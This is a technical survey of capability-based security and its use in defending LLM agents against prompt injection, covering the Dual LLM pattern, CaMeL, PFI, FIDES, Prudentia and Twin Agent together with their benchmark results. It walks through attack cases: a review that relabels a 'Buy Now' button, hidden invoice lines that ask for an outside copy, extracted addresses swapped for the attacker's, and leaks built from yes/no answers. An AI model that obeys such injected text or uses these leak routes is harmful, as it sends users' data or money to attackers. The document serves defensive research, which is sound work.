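Much of the doubt goes back to a short 1984 paper by W. E. Boebert. He considered a military-style system in which users have clearances and documents have classifications. Users may read only documents at or below their own level and write only to documents at or above it. The second rule is known as the star property. Together, the rules should prevent information from moving to a lower level.

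As Miller and colleagues retell the argument, Alice works at the lower level and Bob at the upper one. Each level has one segment of memory, Low and High. A trusted program issues capabilities to read or write a segment according to the two rules. Alice can read and write Low and can write to High. Bob can read and write High and can read Low. The attack has four steps:

1. Alice stores her capability to write to Low inside Low itself, which she is entitled to do.
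2. Bob, who is entitled to read Low, takes the capability out and now holds it.
3. Bob reads a secret from High and uses his new capability to write it into Low.
4. Alice reads the secret.

Each step uses a genuine capability in a way it permits, yet the secret has moved to a lower security level. Boebert concluded that an unmodified capability machine, one in which capabilities are the only control on access to memory, could not enforce the star property. Gong's 1989 paper cited him for the broader claim that such a machine could not solve the confinement problem either.

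Miller and colleagues accept that the attack works in the system Boebert described. Their objection is to the second step, which assumes that permission to read data from a segment includes permission to take capabilities out of it. Most capability systems treat these as different operations. The trusted program can then issue separate permissions for each and let only data cross between levels:

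| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | read and write data, read and write capabilities | write data |
| Bob | read data | read and write data, read and write capabilities |

Alice can still store her capability in Low. Bob can read only data from Low, so he cannot get a working capability from it, and the attack fails. The system meets Boebert's own definition of an unmodified machine, because capabilities are still its only access control.

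His result does hold for systems in which a capability is just a secret number, such as Amoeba, a distributed operating system. If Alice writes the number into Low, Bob acquires the capability by reading ordinary data. The same applies to E's Swiss numbers. Some such systems, including the Mungi operating system, have added mechanisms to prevent the attack. Whether Boebert was right therefore depends on whether the system can distinguish moving data from moving a capability.

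Miller and Shapiro answer him in another way, which does not need separate permissions. A trusted program can build a one-way channel, or data diode, from two objects that share a variable:

```
make_diode():
    value = 0
    define writer:
        write(n):
            if n is not an integer:
                fail
            value = n
    define reader:
        read():
            return value
    return writer, reader
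```

The lower-level program gets `writer` and the upper-level program gets `reader`. The diode passes only integers, and only upward, so a capability cannot pass through it in either direction. The search used for the courier would return only a "maybe" here, since references join both programs to the diode. To get a "no", someone has to read the diode's code. The trusted program must also create both users' programs from factories, because otherwise they might have another connection besides the diode.

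In 2003, Boebert described his paper as "no more than an offhand remark" and referred readers to a later one by Kain and Landwehr. According to Miller and Shapiro, that paper supports the same claim only by citing and summarising Boebert's. Both replies come from people who built capability systems, but anyone can check the argument by trying the four steps against the table.

A related objection is stronger. In 1997, Wallach and colleagues argued that the system cannot stop two programs that can exchange references from sharing their capabilities, so every program that receives a capability must be trusted with it. Miller and colleagues reply that the system's designer can give two programs no way to exchange references. This answers the claim that confinement is impossible, but it does not help when two untrusted programs must exchange references to do their work.

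### Proofs, and the channels they leave out

In 2000, Shapiro and Samuel Weber gave a formal proof about EROS, a research operating system modelled on KeyKOS. According to Miller and colleagues, Shapiro and Weber verified that any capability system with independent controls on transferring data and transferring capabilities can enforce both confinement and the star property.

In EROS, a program that asks for a new subsystem can find out whether that subsystem will be confined. Shapiro (2005), in a mailing-list message titled *confinement with endogenous verification*, explains that the system can work this out when it creates the subsystem, without analysing its code, because the answer depends on the references that the subsystem starts with. If none of them provides a way to send anything out, the subsystem can communicate only through references that the requesting program chooses to add.

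The proof concerns a mathematical model of EROS, so a programming error in the real kernel could still let a capability escape. A later project closed much of this gap for seL4, another capability-based kernel. *seL4 Enforces Integrity* presents a machine-checked proof that also holds for the kernel's C code. One property it deals with is authority confinement, which means a program cannot pass authority to others without explicit authority to do so. For hardware, *Morello-Cerise* (2025) proves that Arm's Morello design can keep software components isolated from one another even alongside arbitrary unknown code. Testing could not establish this, because nobody can test every program an attacker might write.

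Proofs about references cover only the communication that a system provides on purpose. Lampson introduced the term covert channel for a route that nobody intended for communication. For example, a confined service can alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use while a program outside measures how fast the machine is running. The signal is noisy, but suitable coding can make the message reliable as long as the service has any measurable effect on the system's speed. The reference graph does not show this channel because no reference connects the two programs.

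His remedy is to let the customer specify the service's outside effects in advance and have the operating system enforce them, which may mean slowing the service down or generating pointless disk activity. Because this can be very inefficient, he suggests that a customer willing to accept some leakage could limit the channel's capacity instead. Even a slow channel can matter if the secret is short. At one bit per second, a 128-bit key leaks in just over two minutes.

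A covert channel carries only bits. In a system that keeps capabilities separate from data, a service can use the channel to leak an invoice's contents but not a capability to the invoice, because the receiver cannot turn bits into a valid reference. If capabilities are secret numbers, the service can leak a 128-bit capability in the same two minutes, and whoever receives it can use the object directly.

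## How can an agent pass on data that it never reads?

A language model holds any reference as a string in its context. The model can copy that string, misspell it, or write a similar one that nobody gave it. Processor tags and programming language rules cannot prevent this, because they protect values in memory. The other two protections in capability systems, a table of real references and a number too long to guess, also work for strings.

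### Why a guessable name can be safe

Several agent designs use a table, with names as simple as #DATA0 and #DATA1. The resolver keeps the table for the session. When an employee has asked an assistant to forward a supplier's invoice, it might look like this:

```
#DATA0  ->  the subject line of the supplier's email
#DATA1  ->  the body of the email
#DATA2  ->  the attached invoice
```

When the planner writes #DATA2 in a tool call, the resolver gives the tool the invoice. As with a Unix file descriptor, the string is only an index into a table, and the table entry grants the access. An outsider who knows the string "#DATA2" gains nothing, because they can't make tool calls in this session, and in any other session the string refers to a different entry or to none. An invented name such as #DATA7 fails, and if the planner confuses #DATA1 with #DATA2, the approver receives only text that the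 planner was allowed to send anyway.

The resolver needs a separate table for each session, because with a shared table a planner could reach other users' files by trying successive numbers. It must also replace names only in what the planner wrote, not in the data it inserts. Otherwise a supplier could type "#DATA5" into an invoice and have the resolver paste another document in its place.

Language models also work better with short names. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* reports that the company's model Claude was more precise in retrieval tasks and made fewer things up when tools replaced long random identifiers with meaningful names, or even numbers counted from zero.

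Guessable names become dangerous when the planner's context also contains text written by an outsider. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on agents that operate a web browser. A page-reading tool gives the model a summary in which every button and piece of text has a number, and a table outside the model links the numbers to the real page elements. The summary also contains whatever visitors have written on the page.

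On a shopping site, an attacker can post a review containing a line in the format of the page summary. The line describes a "Read More" button and gives it the number of the real "Buy Now" button, which the attacker can predict because the tool numbers elements in order. When a user asks for a summary of the reviews, the model tries to click "Read More", the agent looks up the number, and the click buys the product. The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser. It failed on ChatGPT Atlas, which gives elements random identifiers at run time.

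The attacker never changed the table in these tests, and the number still referred to the same object. The false line only changed what the number appeared to refer to. A design with guessable names therefore has to keep outsiders' text away from the planner.

### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing an assistant into two models and an ordinary program so that the planner can pass on data without reading it. The planner, which Willison calls the privileged model, takes the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model may read untrusted text but has no tools, and Willison expects it to "go rogue at any moment". The program, which he calls the controller, acts as the resolver. It runs the tools, starts the models and stores results in variables, his word for opaque references.

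Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The planner requests the email and assigns the result to $VAR1. The controller fetches the email and stores its text under that name without passing it to the planner. The planner then requests a summary of $VAR1 from the quarantined model. The controller replaces $VAR1 with the text in that request, stores the model's summary as $VAR2, and sends the planner only a notice that the summary is ready. The planner writes a reply containing $VAR2, and the controller replaces $VAR2 with the summary before displaying the reply to the user.

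Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list of categories, the controller can check that its answer is on the list and then show the planner that answer. A hostile email could cause a wrong choice, but it could not pass its own text to the planner.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) includes the dual-model arrangement as the fourth of six patterns. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, the input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The paper treats its third pattern as a special case of the fourth. Under the third pattern, an agent that collects invoices can start a separate quarantined model for each file and accept only a yes or no on whether the file is an invoice. An attacker can then get a malicious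 file counted as an invoice, but could also do that by sending a real invoice.

Looser limits on what gets through are harder to judge. In another of the paper's cases, a coding agent learns about outside software only through a strict format, with method names of at most 30 characters. Willison (2025), in his post *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, wonders whether an attacker could do damage even so, with a method called `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance()`. (The Unix command `rm -rf` deletes whole directories.)

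The quarantined model still reads an injection in full when the text is hidden from the planner. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that uses the quarantined model to draft a reply to an email. An instruction in the email could make the model hide confidential information in the draft using invisible characters, or address an instruction to the user's colleagues. The planner would then send the draft without reading it.

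The quarantined model can also supply a false value for a correct plan. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes this flaw, which researchers at Google DeepMind had found in Willison's design. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting. The planner has the quarantined model extract Bob's address from the meeting notes. An attacker who can write in the notes can make the model return a different address. The planner passes on the variable as planned, and the document goes to the attacker.

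Willison had listed other weaknesses in 2023. A user might paste hostile text into the request, or the displayed text might persuade the user to copy private data into a stranger's website. A programmer who adds a feature might also let untrusted text through to the planner by mistake, which would undo the protection. He called his solution "pretty bad", but had no better one for assistants that need both private data and tools.

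In DeepMind's CaMeL, the planner writes a program that uses such variables. The "capabilities" in CaMeL's name, however, are tags that record where each value came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) therefore models them as information-flow labels, not as references that give access to an object.

### Prompt Flow Integrity

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) combines opaque references with a check on where the hidden data ends up. Its system, PFI, gives the planner all the user's permissions and the quarantined model a separate, weaker access token. By default this token grants no access, so the quarantined model has only the data that the planner sends it. A developer can let it use tools that involve no private data, such as web search. Each request starts a new quarantined model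 with an empty context, so nothing carries over from earlier requests.

PFI hides only untrusted data. For every tool result it records attributes such as the sender of an email or the address of a web page, and a policy decides from these which results the planner may see as plain text. The default policy trusts nothing, but tool developers and users can mark sources as trusted. PFI stores each untrusted value in a table together with its attributes, and gives the planner a data ID, the paper's term for an opaque reference. The names of fields stay visible, so the planner may see that a file has the name #DATA0 and the content #DATA1. (FIDES, the planner proposed in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, also stores hidden results in variables.)

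The planner can write a data ID in a tool call or in its final answer, and PFI then substitutes the stored value.

The planner can also send the ID to a quarantined model with a list of the information it wants and the type of each item, such as a date, a number or an email address. The quarantined model reads the raw data and fills in the list. PFI stores the answers in the table and gives the planner new IDs for them. Any part of the input may have influenced an answer, so each answer inherits the attributes of everything the quarantined model received.

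Such a request releases a little trusted information, because the planner chooses the item names. A name like "disputed_total" would reveal to the quarantined model that the company disputes the invoice. Kim and colleagues accept this declassification (a deliberate release of protected information) as necessary. They consider the risk small because the planner has received no untrusted text when it chooses the names.

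The third use is for tasks where the user wants the agent to follow outside instructions, such as a program's installation guide. The planner requests an item of type "prompt" from the quarantined model. If the user approves, PFI puts the extracted text into the planner's context unchanged. The separation between the two models no longer applies to that text, and the planner may act on it with all the user's permissions.

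Two checks run outside the models. The first covers data and raises an alert when a tool call contains a data ID and the quarantined model would not be allowed to make that call itself. It also raises an alert when a data ID appears in the final answer, since an attacker could use the answer to mislead the user. The second covers control and raises an alert whenever the planner requests a prompt. Each alert shows the user the raw data, its origin and where it would go. The checks look only for data IDs and for the type "prompt", so an attacker cannot get past them with persuasive text, which might work on a language model that judges whether an action is safe.

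### The invoice, step by step

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to forward the supplier's latest invoice to the colleague who approves payments and to mention the total in the covering note. The invoice contains the hidden line asking for a copy to go to an outside address. The policy trusts the employee's contact list but not email from suppliers. The process might look like this:

| Planner writes | Tool or quarantined model receives | Planner sees afterwards |
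|---|---|---|
| Find the payments approver in the contacts | The same request | The approver's address, as plain text |
| Find the latest invoice email from the supplier | The same request | Subject #DATA0, body #DATA1, attachment #DATA2 |
| Ask the quarantined model for the total in #DATA2, as a number | The full text of the invoice, including the hidden line | Total: #DATA3 |
| Send an email to the approver's address with the text "Total: #DATA3" and the attachment #DATA2 | The approver's address, the text "Total: 900" and the invoice, once the employee has approved | A message that the email has gone |

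The hidden line enters a model's context only in the third step. Even if the quarantined model follows it, that model can't send anything, because it has no mail tool. It can return a false total, but whatever it returns goes into the table as #DATA3, so the planner never reads it.

In the fourth step, PFI raises an alert because the call contains two data IDs and goes to the mail tool, which the quarantined model may not use. The employee can check the total and see that both values came from the supplier's email. If the alert displays the invoice as plain text, the employee can also see the white-on-white line. After the employee approves the call, the approver gets the invoice exactly as the supplier sent it, including the hidden line. An assistant that reads the approver's mail would have to deal with that line again.

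The outcome is less certain if the approver is not in the contacts and the planner has to take the address from the supplier's email. The quarantined model then extracts an address, which the planner sees as a reference such as #DATA4. A hostile line in the email could make this the attacker's address, as in the example with Bob. PFI would show the address behind #DATA4 in its alert, but the invoice stays in the company only if the employee notices that the address is wrong.

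### What the tests found

Kim and colleagues tested PFI with four models from 2024 on a modified version of the AgentDojo benchmark. They changed 10 of the benchmark's 97 tasks to involve untrusted data, for example by having the agent consult user reviews instead of ratings. They also added 97 "data injection" attacks, which contain no instructions, only false information or phishing links. They count such an attack as successful if the agent uses the attacker's data directly in an operation that needs the user's permissions.

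Their main measure is the share of tasks that an agent completes without any attack on the task succeeding. The table compares PFI with an ordinary agent that has no defence:

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Completed with no successful attack, no defence | Completed with no successful attack, PFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 12% | 62% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 23% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% | 44% | 65% |
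| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65% | 32% | 47% |

No attack succeeded against PFI with any of the models, so its column also gives the share of tasks it completed at all. That share is 15 to 20 percentage points below the ordinary agent's.

The researchers also ran 19 tasks in which the agent used shell commands on a system with private files and a directory that other applications could write to. The ordinary agent completed at most one task without a successful attack, while PFI completed 58% to 68%, depending on the model. The test is small, and the researchers wrote 14 of the tasks themselves.

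The paper's comparison with an earlier system, f-secure LLM, shows what opaque references achieve alone. It reproduces that system by switching off PFI's alerts and its conversion of data into prompts. This version still stopped injected instructions, because the attackers' text was hidden from the planner, but it did not stop data injection, because their false data still reached the tools. It completed 40% of the AgentDojo tasks and 11% of the shell tasks without a successful attack.

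PFI's perfect record against attacks depends on counting an attack as stopped if PFI raised an alert, on the grounds that the user might then refuse. But many harmless tasks also need the user's approval before they can finish, so the scores assume a user who approves every harmless alert and refuses every harmful one.

PFI raised an average of 1.49 alerts per AgentDojo task, compared with 4.11 for an agent that asks before every tool call. Kim and colleagues report no false alarms, but they count an alert as correct whenever untrusted data reaches a privileged operation, even if the data is harmless, such as a legitimate invoice being forwarded. Willison predicted in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and Kim and colleagues concede that some may approve alerts blindly.

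The number of alerts also depends on the policy, which the researchers wrote by hand for the tests. Its trusted sources were private files, several news sites, all email from the user's company, and every web address ending in .gov or .edu. PFI shows text from these sources directly to the planner, so if an attacker took over a colleague's mail account, an injection sent from it would reach the planner without an alert.

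The extra model calls made PFI slower and more expensive. On AgentDojo, the average time per task rose from 5.5 to 8.9 seconds, and the amount of text the models processed nearly doubled. On the shell tasks, PFI took about three times as long as the ordinary agent and processed three and a half times as much text. One reason was that the planner had no information about why a quarantined model had failed to answer a request, so it kept issuing commands as if a file were missing or a permission were wrong. The researchers suggest letting the quarantined model choose from a fixed set of error messages that the planner may see.

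Kim and colleagues also examined 108 tasks that the ordinary agent completed and PFI did not. In 59 of them the planner used data IDs incorrectly, and in 23 it wrote a poor request to the quarantined model. In another six, the data IDs confused the planner about data that it could read in full. They expect better prompts, or training with data IDs, to reduce these errors. Newer models may make fewer of them, but no model can base a decision on text it cannot read.

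## How much can an agent do without looking inside?

An assistant asked to forward the latest invoice makes the same tool calls whether the invoice is for 90 euros or 9,000. But if it may pay the invoice only when the total is under 1,000 euros, it must first learn whether the total is below that limit. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a study by researchers at Microsoft, formally defines this difference and measures how many ordinary office tasks are of each kind.

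### Tasks that one plan always solves

In the study, a task consists of a request, a list of tools and the set of all states that the user's data might be in, such as every mailbox the assistant might find. A solution is a sequence of tool calls that ends in a reply to the user, and which sequences work can depend on the state. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence solves it in every state, and data-dependent if none does. Forwarding is data-independent only if "send #DATA2 to the approver" counts as the same call whatever text #DATA2 stands for.

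A planner that only passes references can reliably solve only data-independent tasks. Before its first call, its context contains the user's request and the tool descriptions, neither of which depends on the data, so it makes the same first call for every mailbox. The resolver stores the result and returns a name such as #DATA0, which is also the same for every mailbox, so the second call and all later ones are the same too. Randomness in the model's output can vary the calls, but this variation doesn't depend on the data, so the planner can solve a task that requires different calls for different data only by luck.

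This argument assumes that the references themselves reveal nothing. In one of the study's tests, the user asked to have Alice added to the channel with the fewest messages in Slack, a workplace chat program. The planner could not read the channels' names or messages. But each message came back as its own set of references, and one channel returned an empty list, so the planner added Alice to that channel. To prevent this, a system would have to put the whole list behind one reference.

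### Three errands with email

The researchers explain the limits with three requests that all begin with reading the latest three emails. They judge each plan by the informal rule that a tool call is safe if the model produced it from trusted inputs alone. Email is untrusted because anybody can send it.

In one request, the user asks the agent to send the emails to a colleague in Slack. An ordinary planner would break the rule, because it would have the emails' text in its context when it wrote the call to the sending tool. A planner that uses references needs only two calls, one to fetch the emails and one to send what the reference stands for.

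If the user wants a summary sent instead, a model has to read the emails. The planner has the quarantined model write the summary, as in Willison's design, and sends it by reference. The task is still data-independent, because fetching, summarising and sending are the right calls whatever the three emails contain.

The remaining request is to create a calendar event if one of the emails asks for a meeting. No single sequence works for every mailbox, so the planner has to learn whether there is such a request. It doesn't have to learn anything else. FIDES, the planner that the researchers built, can do it like this (with shortened names):

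```
1. read_emails(3)                                  -> #EMAILS
2. ask(#EMAILS, "Is there a meeting request?",
       answer type: yes/no)                        -> #ANSWER
3. inspect(#ANSWER)                                -> yes
4. ask(#EMAILS, "What are the event details?",
       answer type: event)                         -> #DETAILS
5. set_event(#DETAILS)
```

If the third call returns "no", the planner stops. The quarantined model answers both questions, and the planner sees only the word "yes". An attacker gains little by forcing a false "yes", because a real meeting request would have the same effect. A false "no" is more serious. The quarantined model reads all three emails together, so an instruction in one could make it overlook a genuine request in another.

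### Hiding by label

The planner in the proof hides every tool result. FIDES hides a result only if showing it would restrict what the planner may do next. To decide this, it labels every piece of data as "trusted" or "untrusted" and records the set of people who may read it. A value made from several others is untrusted if any of them is, and its readers are the people who may read all of them. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one document, and Ben, Carl and Dora another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both.

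The conversation also has a label, which combines the labels of everything in it. When a tool returns a result, FIDES checks whether each field would make the conversation's label more restrictive. If so, FIDES stores the field and shows the planner a reference. Otherwise, it shows the planner the plain text. For example, the planner might see the date of an email next to a reference to the body. Once the conversation contains untrusted text, FIDES shows any further untrusted text, because hiding it would gain nothing.

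The planner's decision to call a tool has the conversation's label, while each stored value that FIDES inserts into the call keeps its own label. A policy for a messaging tool can therefore require that the call and the recipient come from a trusted conversation, but allow untrusted text in the message. An ordinary program checks the policy before the tool runs.

The planner can also open a reference, which adds its contents to the conversation. The conversation then takes on the contents' label, and the policy blocks any later call that needs a trusted conversation. Even opening the "yes" in the calendar example would have this effect, because the quarantined model derived it from untrusted emails.

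To allow for such answers, the researchers add a type to the label. They rank types by how much information they can carry, with yes/no answers at the bottom, choices from a fixed list above them, and free text at the top. The software that runs the quarantined model restricts its output to the chosen type, a technique called constrained decoding. A policy may accept an untrusted yes/no answer as the basis for creating an event while rejecting untrusted free text. This is a deliberate exception to the rule about trusted inputs, and for confidential data it is a declassification. (The paper's formal guarantee, called explicit secrecy, covers data that calls pass on directly and leaves out what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of calls.)

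### Twenty questions

A yes/no answer carries at most one bit of information, but a planner can ask more than one question. With *n* answers it can tell apart 2^*n* possibilities, so 20 answers are enough to tell apart 1,048,576.

A planner that may not see the total of an invoice can still work it out from yes/no answers. Suppose the total is a whole number of euros between 0 and 1,048,575. The planner first asks whether it is at least 524,288. The answer rules out half of the range, and each further question halves what is left, so twenty questions identify the exact total. A four-digit PIN takes 14 questions, because there are 10,000 PINs and 13 answers can distinguish only 2^13 = 8,192 values, while 14 can distinguish 16,384. Fewer questions are needed when each has more than two possible answers. A choice among *k* options gives as much information as log2(*k*) yes/no answers, so ten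 choices among four options also distinguish 2^20 values.

The labels in FIDES do not record how many answers the planner has received. Combining two labels of type yes/no gives another label of type yes/no, so a policy that allows one such answer also allows twenty. If the policy exempts these answers from its confidentiality rules, the planner can use them to work out a protected value, such as a total, and then write it in an outgoing message as its own text. To prevent this, the policy would need to limit the number of answers about each protected value.

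Injection is a smaller worry here because the planner writes the questions. An attacker who controls all twenty answers can choose among 2^20 patterns of "yes" and "no", but can only push the planner towards actions it was already considering. The attacker could send a new instruction only if the planner asked for it letter by letter.

### How often attacks succeeded

The researchers tested their planners on the 97 tasks of the AgentDojo benchmark, mostly with GPT-4o. AgentDojo has no trust labels, so they marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark uses it. For example, one attack in the body of an email made all email bodies untrusted.

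The researchers compared FIDES with an ordinary planner, which reads everything, and with a planner that only passes references, running each with and without policy checks. The tested version of FIDES had the quarantined model and could open references, but it lacked constrained decoding, which the researchers thought unnecessary for most of the tasks. The tests therefore did not measure how resistant typed answers are to attack.

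For the security tests, the researchers combined each user's task with every attacker's goal in the same suite of tasks. The injected text gave instructions and named the tools to call. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary planner, 21 against FIDES and none against the planner that only passed references. FIDES was vulnerable because, with the checks off, its planner could open an untrusted text and then continue as before. With the checks on, the researchers counted no successful injections against any planner.

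The paper does not report the total number of attempts. The original AgentDojo has 629 combinations of task and goal, and later versions have more because its developers adopted extra goals from *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a modified copy of the benchmark. If the study used at least the original 629, the 152 successes are at most 24% of the attempts. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's comment that almost all attacks on the ordinary planner succeeded.

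The zeros also depend on what counts as a successful attack. With the checks on, AgentDojo's scoring recorded 20 successful attacks against the ordinary planner, 14 against the planner that only passed references and 3 against FIDES. The researchers inspected these cases and rejected all of them. In some, the policy had blocked the call, but AgentDojo counted it because the planner had tried to make it. In others, the policy allowed the action, such as adding a calendar event with no other participants. A few injections changed only the wording of an answer, for example to make the assistant praise a particular hotel, which FIDES does not try to prevent.

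Most of the tested policies also did not check whether a call's arguments were trustworthy. For example, the policy for sending money required only that the planner decide on the payment in a trusted conversation. If the quarantined model extracted an attacker's account number from an invoice, the payment would pass the check. The tests did not measure this risk because the attacks contained instructions, not false data. FIDES can enforce a stricter policy.

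### How many tasks the planners completed

The researchers also classified the tasks by hand. Going by their percentages, a planner can solve 26 tasks by passing references alone. Another 51 are data-independent but need the quarantined model to read something, and 20 are data-dependent. The mix varies a good deal between suites. No travel task can be solved by passing references alone, while more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks are data-dependent.

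The next table shows the percentage of tasks each planner completed when there was no attack. All columns are for GPT-4o except the last, which is for o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

| Suite | Ordinary, no checks | Ordinary, with checks | References only, no checks | FIDES, with checks | FIDES with o1, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 47.5 | 59.0 | 64.5 |
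| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 43.0 | 41.0 | 68.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 57.4 | 52.5 | 56.2 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 38.1 | 47.6 | 54.3 |

Policy checks also stop attacks on the ordinary planner, but they block much of its work because almost anything it reads makes its conversation untrusted. Averaged over the four suites, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary planner under the same checks. FIDES did worse than the ordinary planner on the travel suite, where the policy lets many tools run in an untrusted conversation as long as no confidential data leaks. The ordinary planner could use these tools freely, while GPT-4o often made mistakes with references. With o1, the average advantage of FIDES rose to 16 points.

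In theory, the planner that only passed references should have completed none of the travel tasks, yet it completed 43%. The researchers found several reasons. AgentDojo sometimes accepted incomplete work. Some tasks called for no action, so a planner that gave up was right. And the model guessed. It recommended a suitable hotel without having seen any ratings. When a user asked about the price of a New Year's gift, it picked the only transaction dated 1 January. With o1, the same kind of planner completed 2% of the travel tasks and 17% of the Slack tasks, close to the 0% and 19% that the classification predicts. GPT-4o's higher scores therefore owe a lot to luck and lenient marking. (o1 had its own difficulties, and completed only about half as many workspace tasks as it should have been able to.)

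The researchers found that the policy had blocked most of the tasks that FIDES failed with GPT-4o, as intended. Many banking tasks ask the assistant to read a file and do what it says, such as paying a bill. Opening the file makes the conversation untrusted, and the policy then forbids payments. The user wants the assistant to follow the file's instructions, but FIDES cannot tell whether an attacker has altered them.

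Other failures came from the model's mistakes, such as mixing up the names of references or looking at data it didn't need. In one Slack task, the user had already named the channel, but the planner fetched the list of channels anyway, which made its conversation untrusted. Tests without policy checks isolate the loss caused by the difficulty of working with references. In those tests, FIDES's completion rate was 23.7 percentage points lower than the ordinary planner's with GPT-4o, but only 6.3 points lower with o1.

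One task succeeded when it should have failed. A user asked the assistant to change the account password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planner could see the amounts and dates, but references hid the subject lines. It treated a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without opening any of the subject lines, which it needed to make that decision. No attacker was involved, and the call passed the check because the conversation was still trusted.

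### Newer models, and a planner that knows the rules

Some of the same researchers have since repeated the AgentDojo tests with newer models than GPT-4o and o1. Their paper, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), also presents Prudentia, a modified version of FIDES. The FIDES planner isn't given the policies, so it gets information about them only when a check blocks a call. Prudentia includes each tool's policy in the tool's description, and its planner keeps track of the conversation's label. Prudentia also instructs the planner to explain, before opening a reference, why it needs to open it and which calls it plans to make afterwards.

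The next table gives the percentage of AgentDojo tasks that each planner completed without asking a person to approve anything. All three had the same policy checks.

| Model | Ordinary planner | FIDES | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 50.3 | 42.5 |
| o3-mini | 35.5 | 50.1 | 59.1 |
| o4-mini | 42.5 | 53.2 | 59.4 |
| GPT-5 | 43.4 | 57.1 | 72.7 |

Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 raised FIDES's score by only 7 points. It raised Prudentia's by 30, although Prudentia had done worse than FIDES with GPT-4o. Explaining the rules to the model seems to help only if it is good enough to plan around them. An ordinary GPT-5 agent completed 72.3% of the tasks when a person approved every call that could have serious consequences. Prudentia with GPT-5 did about as well without any approvals.

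When Prudentia needs a person, it can ask them to vouch for a text instead of approving individual calls. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email that lists ten things to do. If the user endorses the email, FIDES's checks treat it as trusted, and the agent can carry out all ten without asking for ten separate approvals. With GPT-5, Prudentia needed 7.3 interventions over all completed tasks, compared with 41.3 for FIDES. However, each endorsement carries more risk than an approval. If the user overlooks a hidden line in the email, that line becomes trusted too, and no later check will block what it makes the planner do.

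These figures come from runs without attacks, and they assume that the user approves every call in a task that ends successfully. Prudentia is also expensive. With GPT-4o, a banking task cost 0.38 US cents with the ordinary planner, 1.54 with FIDES and 3.86 with Prudentia. The researchers had not tried to reduce these costs.

The same paper shows that an agent loses little when content is hidden from it, if its task is data-independent. In WASP, a benchmark for agents that operate a web browser, the agent has to upvote or comment on posts in copies of Reddit and the software site GitLab. The posts may contain injections, but the agent can do the task without reading them. Attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site, but never diverted Prudentia. Prudentia needed no approvals, and because injected text could not distract it, it completed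 at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent in every setting.

FIDES-style checks did not stop every attack when other researchers rebuilt them and tested them with GLM-4.6, a newer model. *A2M* (2026) reports that three kinds of attack using results from third-party tools still succeeded in 11% to 23% of cases. The original system might have done better or worse than this reconstruction.

Better policies may recover some of the lost tasks. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) record which earlier messages and tool results could have influenced each action. A policy can then block an outgoing email only if the email depends on both an untrusted document and a sensitive file. On AgentDojo, they found this about as secure as information-flow labels, and agents completed substantially more tasks. *APPA* (2026) adds an automatic search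 for a permitted alternative whenever a check blocks a call.

### Short hints

In some tasks, almost every decision depends on the data. A coding agent can't plan a bug fix without knowing what the bug is, and the description often comes from a stranger. Learning about the bug through yes/no questions would be slow. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) lets the planner see untrusted information in plain words, but only a little at a time.

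The system has two agents with nearly the same instructions. The Explore Agent reads everything, including the untrusted text and the record of what the other agent has done so far, but cannot carry out any actions. The Safe Agent acts, but never sees the untrusted text. Before each action, the Explore Agent may send the Safe Agent a hint of at most 100 or 200 characters, depending on the test. Since the Explore Agent can see what information the Safe Agent already has, it can send just what is needed for the next step, such as the name of the failing function, instead of summarising the whole bug report.

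The design assumes that attackers need long texts to take over a recent model. The system truncates or blocks any hint over the length limit, and a language model checks each hint for injections. The Safe Agent's instructions also tell it to treat hints only as background information.

Hu and colleagues tested Twin Agent on three benchmarks. For the first, they took 232 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real problems in open-source software, and added to each bug report an instruction for the agent to write a secret code to a file or delete a file. The other two were AgentDojo and a set of 60 finance and customer-management tasks from DecodingTrust-Agent.

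| Benchmark and model | Agent | Tasks completed (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | Ordinary | 61.2 | 97.0 |
| | Two models, no hints | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Twin Agent | 62.5 | 0.0 |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Ordinary | 61.9 | 41.5 |
| | CaMeL | 30.9 | 0.0 |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9 | 0.1 |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, GPT-5.2 | Ordinary | 95.0 | 10.0 |
| | Twin Agent | 95.0 | 3.3 |
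| DecodingTrust-Agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Ordinary | 96.7 | 26.7 |
| | Twin Agent | 93.3 | 3.3 |

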